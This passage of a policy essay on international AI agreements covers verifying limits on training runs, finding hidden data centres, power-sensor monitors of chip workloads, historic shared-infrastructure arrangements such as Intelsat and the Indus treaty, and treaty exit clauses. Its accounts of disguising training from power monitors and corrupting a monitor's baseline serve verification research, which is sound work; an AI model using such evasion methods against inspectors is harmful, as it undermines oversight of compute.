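The forecast is strongest for agreements that would ban only military uses. To check a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would need to know only how much computing went into a model, not what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. That ban would have been much easier to check, but the civilian economy would have lost its cars and trucks. A limit on large training runs would likewise restrict commercial AI, and inspectors could still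 learn a great deal at the data centres.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspecting declared sites is of little use if a state has enough chips elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding such chips the part of verification most likely to fail. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but they estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

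Large data centres can be found in satellite images by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched these images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These findings assume no deliberate concealment, which Koopmanschap and Barten think could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

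A hidden site at the lower end of that range would be a serious violation. At the speed assumed in the first section, 10,000 chips could complete that section's run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in just under a year. Advances in training methods will let a site of the same size produce better models, so inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

### Methods that exist and methods still on paper

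The methods available today rely mainly on people. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that states could start physical inspections at once, by counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips aren't moved. States could also interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count these among six separate ways of checking compliance, but consider their effectiveness unclear. It depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

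The other three methods in their list are security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around all three until researchers have made substantial progress.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a power sensor in the laboratory. A probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, answered requests or did other work. A program told the three kinds of activity apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because power dips briefly each time the chip updates the model's weights.

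The researchers also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The most successful disguise mixed answering requests with short updates to a small set of added weights. Even after training on other disguises, the detection program identified this one only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detected the dip in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheating party would have needed more time or more chips.

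*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what declared work looks like in a chip's supply current and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to guess how a state might cheat. It caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

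Using such a monitor on a real data centre would be much harder. At the same rate, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would trigger alarms on many chips together, so inspectors could ignore most false alarms by reacting only to such groups, but nobody has shown that this works. An operator can also corrupt the recording from which the monitor learns. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of declared work used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

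Measuring a whole building would need fewer probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this and finds that training adds a regular rhythm to the power a site draws, but the rhythm can disappear if the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter happens to damp that frequency. The trade-off applies to sensors too, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the design and weights of models from physical signals of this kind.

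Other methods exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable into and out of a data centre and compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

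This device comes closest to the neutron detector because it separates evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, but nobody has built it. It would make the results of secret training hard to send out over the cables, but it would not detect the training itself. Someone would still have to stop staff from carrying the results out by hand.

### Checking training and checking deployment

Most of these methods are designed to check training. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have time to notice it before it ends. Deployment is much harder to watch. About twenty chips can run a copy of the model in the first section, so inspectors would have to know where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

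One proposal would let a data centre run models but not train them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas answering a request in text requires very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between the groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

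An agreement might also require developers to test a model before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the released model was the one that passed. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed mode that neither side can look into, which could help compare the tested and released models without revealing their weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

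Even when inspectors have the right model, they may not be able to tell whether it is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, and that no comparable measurement can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. A limit on the number of operations used in training avoids this problem but may miss part of the danger. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities after training if its operator gives it more computing time to reason about each problem.

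## Infrastructure that states own or run together

A limit on weapons or training runs needs inspectors because a state can break it in secret. Agreements on shared infrastructure, meaning a technical system or waterway that several states own, run or depend on together, need them much less. The other states would soon notice if a country closed its stretch of a river to foreign ships or stopped sending fuel to a joint space station.

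There are other reasons to expect shared infrastructure to outlast arms limits. The parties use it every day, so they can see what they gain, whereas an arms limit mostly protects them from a danger that a new government may not believe in. A party that leaves may also lose the service, and sometimes the separate parts of the infrastructure do not work on their own.

The repeated game shows roughly how much this could matter. With a temptation of 5, a reward of 3 and a punishment of 1, an agreement held only if governments valued next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Suppose a satellite network also gives each member 3 points a year, but a member that stops paying gains only half a point before the others cut it off (T = 3.5) and then has no service (P = 0). The threshold falls to (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 0) = 0.14, so even a very impatient government would keep paying.

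This depends on P staying low. If a new cable would give the member 2.9 points a year without the network, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If the member could get more than 3 on its own, it would leave however patient it was.

### Intelsat under American control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It grew out of the space race. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. They suggested a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the United States already led. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States also wanted to gain influence in developing countries and to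 stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). It made the members joint owners of the satellites, in proportion to what each paid towards an estimated $200 million. Votes on the governing committee matched these shares.

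The shares were based on estimated telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60%. States that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below half. Comsat held the American share and managed the system.

The United States had a majority of the votes by itself, so the other members could never outvote it. Its votes were enough for every decision except fourteen important kinds, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, which also needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee had not decided within sixty days, 8.5% was enough for some of these matters, so the Europeans could not block them forever. The other members could also have halted all business by staying away, because no meeting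 was valid unless members with at least 8.5% of the votes attended alongside the United States. In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the technology. Their companies could win contracts, but only with competitive bids. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

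### The terms of 1973

The interim agreement obliged the United States to call a conference to negotiate permanent terms. This was mainly a concession to the Europeans, who expected to bargain better once their own technology had improved. The Americans also expected Europe's bargaining position to improve. According to Forethought, the United States accepted less influence later in return for a fast start and control over the early technical choices, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

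The conference opened in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia provided the draft that led to a compromise, and the new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the traffic was American, and took management of the system away from Comsat after a transition that ended in 1979. It also set out a procedure for members that wanted separate regional satellites, which the United States had hoped to keep banned. From then on, each member's share followed its actual use of the network.

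In Powell's model, a shift in power can wreck an agreement because the rising side will soon demand new terms. Intelsat's founders planned for this by writing a future renegotiation into the agreement. The Europeans could accept a small share in 1964 because it was temporary, and the Americans got more than eight years of control. It helped that the Americans, as the declining side, had no realistic option of going to war over telephone traffic.

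The United States used its lead to limit what others could do alone. For years only the United States could launch satellites for Western countries, and a 1965 presidential directive barred American launches of satellites that would compete with Intelsat. The United States launched the French and West German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only after the two countries promised not to use it commercially. Europe responded by building its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

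The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so a system that based votes on international calls would have given it very few votes. The Soviet Union proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with its allies in 1971. Every member had one vote, but the network stayed tiny.

Intelsat attracted states that were on bad terms with each other. The list of members in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that Pakistan ratified the new terms on 6 December 1971, three days into a war with India, and that India signed a week after the war ended. China joined in 1977, after Taiwan had left. In 1978 communist Vietnam announced that it would keep the membership held by the South Vietnamese government it had defeated.

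### Whether Intelsat was balanced, and whether it failed

Intelsat's members never had an equal say, but they had reason to stay because their alternatives were worse. European governments considered a rival system in the early 1960s and found that they lacked the technology. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations, and it needed radio frequencies, which were assigned by an international body in which each country had one vote. Forcing an American system on the world would also have been poor propaganda.

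The 1964 arrangement therefore looks like dominance that the other members accepted more readily because they were promised it would end. The 1973 terms came closer to joint control, because the United States could no longer decide anything with its own votes alone. The first terms lasted eight and a half years and the second 28, but this is poor evidence that balance made the second terms last longer, since the members had always meant to replace the first.

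Competition ended the second set. Members launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan allowed private American companies to compete, and the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic in 1988. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices for rich countries, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where it could have charged much more. The rich members lost interest in owning it, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed it to win friends. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

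A survival study would count Intelsat as an agreement that ended after 37 years. But no member had cheated, the satellites kept working, and a small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the privatized company kept serving poor countries. Intelsat achieved its purpose, a worldwide telephone and television network, and then became unnecessary. It was less successful if judged as a way to keep a powerful technology under joint control. Members shared control because they had no other way to get the service, and they gave up that control once they had an alternative.

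### The International Space Station

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries agreed on terms for the International Space Station in 1998. Each partner owns the modules it supplied. The benefits are easy to divide, because the partners share crew time, electricity and laboratory space roughly in proportion to their contributions, while Russia keeps the use of its own segment. A partner can leave on a year's notice.

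The United States and Russia cannot easily run the International Space Station without each other. American solar panels produce most of its electricity, and American gyroscopes keep it pointing the right way. Russian engines move it out of the path of debris and raise its orbit, which drag from the thin air at 400 kilometres gradually lowers. From 2011, when it retired the Space Shuttle, until 2020, the United States also depended on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts.

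Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this. On the first day Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked on social media who would save the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. Yet an American astronaut came home in a Russian capsule five weeks later. In July NASA and the Russian agency agreed to exchange seats, so that an American and a Russian would always be on board even if one country had to ground its capsules. That month Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028.

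Other joint space projects between Russia and Europe ended after the invasion. Russia was going to launch and land Europe's ExoMars rover in 2022, but the European Space Agency ended that cooperation within months of the invasion, and the launch slipped by about six years. Russia also withdrew its rockets and staff from the European launch site in French Guiana. These projects shared partners with the station and faced the same shock at the same time, so the comparison is more informative than most. Europe could leave the Mars mission and accept a long delay, whereas suddenly ending cooperation on the station could have led to the loss of a laboratory that had cost more than $100 billion, and possibly of its crew.

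Russia also had no other station to go to, so prestige may explain its decision as well as engineering does. The dependence was partly an accident, because NASA had planned its own propulsion module but dropped it in 2001 to save money. Since 2022 NASA has tested using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a craft that can bring the station down safely. States this dependent on a rival tend to look for ways to end that dependence, which weakens the tie every year.

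### Urenco

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations in several countries. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies hold the remaining third. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously, so in this case the parties have an equal say.

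The same centrifuges can produce uranium for bombs, so the partners keep the technology from nearly everyone, including customers. Urenco's plant in New Mexico and a French plant both received the centrifuges as "black boxes", which the operators can run without learning how they are built.

Joint ownership suited all three countries. None had to pay for the development alone, and West Germany could obtain uranium enrichment without the alarm that a purely German programme would have caused its neighbours. The arrangement has also been hard to leave. The British government announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its share, and the German owners wanted to sell too. Any buyer would have had to satisfy all three governments, and no sale followed.

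Urenco has lasted more than half a century, but it failed badly at keeping its secrets. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972. The partners shared designs, and Khan saw German ones because they needed translating into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with enough information to start the country's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco could carry on as before because it still had its drawings, so its survival is little evidence that the arrangement controlled the technology. Sharing the technology among three countries also increased the number of people who could steal it.

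Urenco is also weak evidence about rivals. Its three owners were allies throughout, and no crisis between them ever tested the treaty.

### CERN and Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has existed since 1954. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. Members gain access to machines that none of them would build alone, and the results are public. Two members have left, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

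Russia was never a member of CERN. It was an observer without a vote, and its institutes supplied equipment and scientists under agreements with CERN. Soviet physicists had worked with CERN since the 1960s, through most of the Cold War. In March 2022 CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status, and it later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. But CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

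Particle physics has almost no military value, but that was not enough to protect CERN's cooperation with Russia. CERN could run its accelerator without Russia, and it had more than two years to find the money and people it needed to replace the Russian contribution.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, provides a contrast. Its seven members include Russia, the United States, China and the European Union, and each makes different parts of the reactor. In November 2022, about nine months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia shipped a nine-metre magnet ring from St Petersburg. European governments were cutting most ties with Russia but accepted the ring, because expelling Russia would have left the reactor with missing parts.

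### The Rhine commission

The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine is usually called the world's oldest international organisation. The Congress of Vienna created it in 1815, and it first met in 1816. Its members, now Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland, agree on common rules for ships and crews and keep the river open to trade.

Each country controls only its own stretch of the river, and a ship that cannot pass one stretch has much less use for the others. A state that closed its stretch would also invite the others to close theirs. Even so, the countries were slow to agree. The 1815 text provided for free navigation "jusqu'à la mer" (as far as the sea). The Dutch, who held the mouth of the river, argued that this did not mean *into* the sea, and kept charging tolls until the members settled the matter in an 1831 convention. The Mannheim convention of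 1868, which abolished tolls on navigation, is still in force in revised form.

The commission's age is a little misleading, because it could do hardly anything during the two world wars and its membership and terms changed with the balance of power. The Treaty of Versailles moved its headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg, added Britain and Italy, which do not border the Rhine, and gave Germany about a fifth of the seats. Germany left in 1936 and returned only in 1950. The terms the victors dictated lasted less than two decades, while those of 1868 have lasted more than a century and a half. However, Hitler was repudiating most of Germany's obligations at the time, so the commission's composition may have had little to do with Germany's departure.

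The members have needed common rules on the river for two centuries. After each war they revived the commission and kept the old rules where they could.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

Most of the rivers that irrigate Pakistan reach it through India, across the border drawn in 1947. In April 1948 Indian authorities shut off canals that supplied Pakistani fields, and the risk of another shutoff led both countries to negotiate. The World Bank brokered the talks, which took nine years and ended with a treaty signed in Karachi on 19 September 1960.

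The treaty divides the rivers rather than the water in each river. India got the three eastern ones, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and Pakistan got the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. According to Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), the eastern rivers carry about 33 million acre-feet a year and the western ones about 135 million, so Pakistan received about 80% of the water. India kept limited rights on the western rivers, including the right to build hydroelectric plants that store little water. Foreign donors and India helped pay for canals to carry water from the western rivers to Pakistani fields that had relied on the eastern ones. A commission with one member from each country exchanges data and inspects projects, and disputes can go to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration.

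This division left the two countries with little to do together, which probably helped the treaty survive the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. But it also left Pakistan dependent on India, which lies upstream on the western rivers and needs nothing from Pakistan to use its own rivers. For a long time India lacked the dams and tunnels to use much more of Pakistan's water, and because it is itself downstream of China, it had some reason to respect the rights of downstream countries.

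India had been asking to renegotiate the treaty before it suspended it in 2025. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, said in an interview that India's reasons were climate change, new dam technology and worse relations with Pakistan (Krishnan, 2026, *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*). The joint commission last met in May 2022. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India put the treaty "in abeyance", saying it would stay so until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism.

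The Indus Waters Treaty has no provision for "abeyance". *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) cites Naho Mirumachi, a specialist in shared rivers at King's College London, who points out that the text only lets the parties modify or terminate the treaty. Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension* explains that Article XII(4) keeps the treaty in force until India and Pakistan end it by a new agreement, so neither country has a right to leave by itself.

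On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague held unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty remains in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) reports that the court rejected each possible ground for suspension. It found that sovereignty does not entitle a state to drop a treaty, and that even if Pakistan did sponsor terrorism, that would not breach an agreement about water. It also found that India's growing need for energy and the advances in dam building were foreseeable in 1960 or did not radically change India's obligations. The court told India to stop pouring concrete for key parts of its Ratle dam, on the Chenab, until 90 days after a neutral expert decides whether the design complies with the treaty. That decision is expected in July 2027.

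India had refused to take part, and it rejected the award because it believes the World Bank set up the court in breach of the treaty. The court cannot force India to comply. Ayesha Siddiqa, a defence analyst at King's College London, told Krishnan that the ruling gives Pakistan a "moral edge" but may be impossible to implement.

So far India's suspension has changed the exchange of information more than the flow of water. India no longer shares flood warnings and river data, according to Global Rift, and has flushed silt from two reservoirs without telling Pakistan. Experts whom Krishnan quotes agree that India cannot cut off the western rivers, because the storage and canals would take years or decades to build. One planned tunnel would divert about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab, only 1.4% of what the western rivers carry, though the loss could matter more in a dry season.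 Pakistan has said it would treat an attempt to deprive it of its water as an act of war.

As of late November 2026, the suspension continues. India's foreign ministry said on 20 November that there was "absolutely no change" in its position, according to *With Pak minister at SCO, India says its IWT position unchanged* (The Hitavada, 2026). *Pak minister seeks India's invitation for talks on Indus Waters Treaty* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 22 November a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi said he would discuss the treaty if India invited him to, but that India has not done so. Bisaria does not expect India to revive the treaty in its present form. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) calls the treaty legally valid but increasingly dysfunctional in practice.

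The treaty gave the weaker side a generous share and lasted 65 years between enemies, far longer than any of the six arms control agreements that ended. India, which suspended it, was the stronger party, as in most of those six cases, and its alternatives had improved as it learned to build larger works in the mountains. The immediate cause was a quarrel unrelated to water, in which India wanted to put pressure on Pakistan and chose something Pakistan could not do without. An agreement that one party badly needs and the other can spare is an obvious target in such a quarrel.

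### The conditions under which sharing lasts

| Arrangement | Who depended on whom | Military stakes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | All members on the network, until substitutes appeared | Low | Privatised in 2001 |
| Space station | The United States and Russia on each other | Low | Survived the shock of 2022 |
| Urenco | The three owners on each other | High, but among allies | In operation since the early 1970s |
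| CERN and Russia | Mainly Russia on CERN | Very low | Ended in 2024 |
| Rhine commission | Each country on the others' stretches | Low, except in wartime | Active since 1816, with breaks |
| Indus treaty | Pakistan on India | High | Suspended in 2025 |

Mutual dependence distinguishes the agreements that lasted from those that did not better than anything else in the table. Each side must still need the other. Losing the Indus treaty would be disastrous for Pakistan, but that did not restrain India. The harm from ending an agreement therefore helps preserve it only if it would fall on the party most tempted to leave.

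Low military stakes probably make sharing easier to begin, since partners have less to fear from what they reveal. But Russia's agreement with CERN ended even though the military stakes were low, while the Indus treaty held through three wars even though an upstream state could use water as a weapon. Urenco suggests that states can share even a technology with direct military uses, but its partner states were not rivals.

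When the parties can divide a benefit into shares, negotiators can adjust those shares later. Intelsat could change voting shares as traffic changed, and the partners in the International Space Station could trade crew time. But dividing a resource completely, as India and Pakistan did with the Indus rivers, removes the daily cooperation that makes the parties need each other.

An equal say seems to matter less than what members gain by taking part. Members had an equal say in Urenco and on CERN's council, but not in Intelsat or the space station. All four gave their full members more than they could have had alone, at least for several decades, which fits the revised claim about balance. This evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured those gains before the outcome was known.

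### The failures that lists of successes omit

Writers who recommend shared infrastructure tend to mention the Rhine, CERN and the International Space Station because these have lasted long enough to become famous. The technical bodies that lasted well in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of international organisations offer broader evidence that such cooperation endures, but most of them set standards and own no infrastructure. Nobody appears to have listed all jointly owned systems, including those that failed, and calculated their hazard rate.

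Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the East African Community in 1967 and jointly owned their railways, harbours and an airline through it. The benefits were divisible and the military stakes were low at first, but Tanzania and Uganda complained that Kenya gained the most, and after Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda, Tanzania's president refused to meet him. The Community collapsed in 1977, and each country took over its own part of the railway.

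The Suez Canal was under foreign control for much longer. French investors and the British government owned most of the company that ran it. Egypt had sold its shares in 1875 and its claim to part of the profits soon afterwards. British troops guarded the canal from 1882. The last of them left in June 1956, and President Nasser nationalised the company six weeks later. As the revised claim would predict, the one-sided arrangement lasted for decades while troops guarded the canal and ended soon after they left.

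A state can end even strong mutual dependence if it is prepared to pay for an alternative. After the Soviet Union broke up, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania remained part of an electricity grid that operators in Moscow kept in balance. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad relied on the same lines, so a sudden break would have hurt both sides. The Baltic states spent years and about €1.6 billion, most of it from the European Union, on new lines and equipment, while Russia built power stations so that Kaliningrad could supply its own electricity. In February 2025 the three countries disconnected from the Russian grid without power cuts.

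## Exit, expiry and renegotiation

The Baltic states needed years of construction before they could leave the Russian grid, but a party can leave most treaties by sending a letter. A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. Making exit easier can help an agreement last, because more states are willing to join and a dissatisfied party can renegotiate or leave openly instead of cheating.

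Suppose a government thinks a treaty will bring it 2 points of benefit, but sees a 20% chance that circumstances will change and the treaty will instead do it 10 points of harm. If the government could never leave, the treaty's expected value would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and the government would refuse to sign. If leaving would limit the harm to 3 points, the expected value would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the government would join.

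### Leaving openly or cheating

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that withdrawing from a treaty is very different from breaking it, though political scientists often treat the two as the same. A state that withdraws gives notice and acts lawfully, so the other parties cannot punish it for a violation. It also gives up its seat at the treaty's meetings and its influence over future rules. A state that secretly breaks the treaty keeps its seat, and still benefits from the others' compliance, until somebody notices. Open withdrawal is usually better for the other parties because it gives them time to prepare.

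A right to leave also gives a dissatisfied state some bargaining power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that withdrawal is often a last attempt to change an organisation after votes and diplomacy have failed. In 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail. It objected to rates that made parcels from China very cheap to send. The members agreed on new rates, and the United States cancelled its withdrawal before the year was up.

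Withdrawals from multilateral treaties are regular but uncommon. Helfer counted 1,547 between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945. The share was highest, at 14%, for treaties from the late 1940s, which suggests that states often leave outdated treaties.

A country that leaves a treaty loses some later cooperation, but the loss is modest. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt compared how often states ratified agreements with a country before and after it left a treaty. In the seven years after the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that country, while states outside the treaty did not react this way. The damage spread to other fields only when the treaty concerned security or the economy. A government that expected frontier AI to decide the balance of power would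 be unlikely to stay in an agreement to avoid a loss of that size.

### The case for making exit hard

Terms that make it easy for one party to leave also make it easy for its rivals. Helfer acknowledges that states have less reason to invest in complying if they fear that their partners will soon leave. Similarly, a model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) implies that when a country may later leave, the best initial level of cooperation is lower and full cooperation is never the best choice. A government that expected its rival to leave an AI agreement might keep spare data centres ready, which would make the agreement shallower from the start.

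Governments seem to weigh these dangers case by case. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) compares the exit terms of 2,536 treaties that protect companies investing abroad. Some let a party leave at any time, while others bind it for five years to several decades. A few allow withdrawal only during a set window and renew automatically if neither party withdraws then. Democracies whose companies invested abroad tended to get longer commitments when the host country was less democratic, even though the same terms bound the democracies too. If the United States followed this pattern, it would want a long commitment from China. But American governments ended four of the six arms control agreements described earlier, so China would have at least as much reason to ask for one from the United States.

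The evidence that an easy exit attracts members is weak. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) studied 619 environmental treaties. From 2004 to 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for treaties that required more than twelve months' notice than for those that required exactly twelve. Treaties with shorter notice periods had the lowest odds. However, only about a dozen treaties (2%) required more than twelve months' notice, and these had attracted fewer signatures in the previous decade. States were also more willing to sign treaties with built-in flexibility, such as exceptions and ways to change the terms later.

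There is also no good evidence that withdrawal clauses affect how long cooperation lasts. Debre and Dijkstra found that these clauses made no significant difference to whether an international organisation survived. The argument that an easy exit prolongs an agreement is plausible but so far rests mostly on theory and individual cases.

An exit clause can also limit when a country may leave, which can matter more than whether it may leave at all. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined, and the United States was outside the agreement for 107 days, according to Huikuri and Shim. Since changes of government helped to end several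 arms control treaties, a waiting period longer than one presidential term could be valuable. It would not protect against a president who won two terms or one who stopped complying without withdrawing.

Weak states have a particular reason to want the right to leave an agreement. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, founding treaties are more likely to contain vetoes or exit clauses when the founders are unequal in power, and treaties tend to use one in place of the other. A weak state has less need for an exit clause if it can block decisions it opposes.

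### What the law says when a treaty is silent

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the default rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 54** lets a party leave, or the parties end the treaty, as the treaty itself provides. The parties can also do either at any time if all of them consent.
- **Article 56** presumes that a party may *not* leave a treaty that has no clause on ending it or withdrawing from it. The exceptions are treaties whose parties meant to allow withdrawal, or whose nature implies a right to it. A party that has such a right must give at least twelve months' notice.
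- **Article 62** deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A party can rely on one only if the parties did not foresee it, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

Article 62 is deliberately hard to satisfy. The court in The Hague applied much the same test to the Indus Waters Treaty and found that India's growing energy needs and better dams did not justify suspension. Members of an AI agreement would also find the test hard to meet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger beforehand, so the other parties could object that it was foreseen. If drafters want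 such an event to justify leaving, they should say so in the treaty.

Forbidding exit does not always prevent it. Helfer recounts that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. In the 1950s Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, which had no such clause either. All four returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members that had been temporarily absent. The United States then persuaded UNESCO to add a withdrawal clause, and has since used that clause to leave.

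### Agreements that expire on purpose

Many agreements have an end date from the start. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that a fixed term is typical in a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term. States often follow one fixed-term agreement with another, so their cooperation can last much longer than any single agreement.

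Koremenos attributes this to uncertainty about how the gains will be divided in future. A state may refuse permanent terms because they could become very unfavourable, yet accept the same terms for five years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) uses a formal model to predict that fixed terms will be more common when uncertainty is greater and states are more risk-averse, and less common when such terms are burdensome to use. The data supported these predictions.

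Her best example, from *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), is coffee. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and stabilise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African countries expected to grow much more coffee. A limited term let both sides sign because each could bargain again later. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The first term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat's interim agreement similarly postponed a dispute that might have prevented any agreement.

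In the repeated game, renegotiation can preserve an agreement that one state would otherwise break. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, two states that each get 3 points a year both comply. If state A's outside option improves from 1 to 2.9, its threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9) = 0.95, which is above δ, so it starts to cheat. If the two states renegotiate to give A 3.6 and B 2.4, the thresholds become 0.67 and 0.65, and the agreement holds. B loses 0.6 points a year but is still much better off than with no agreement.

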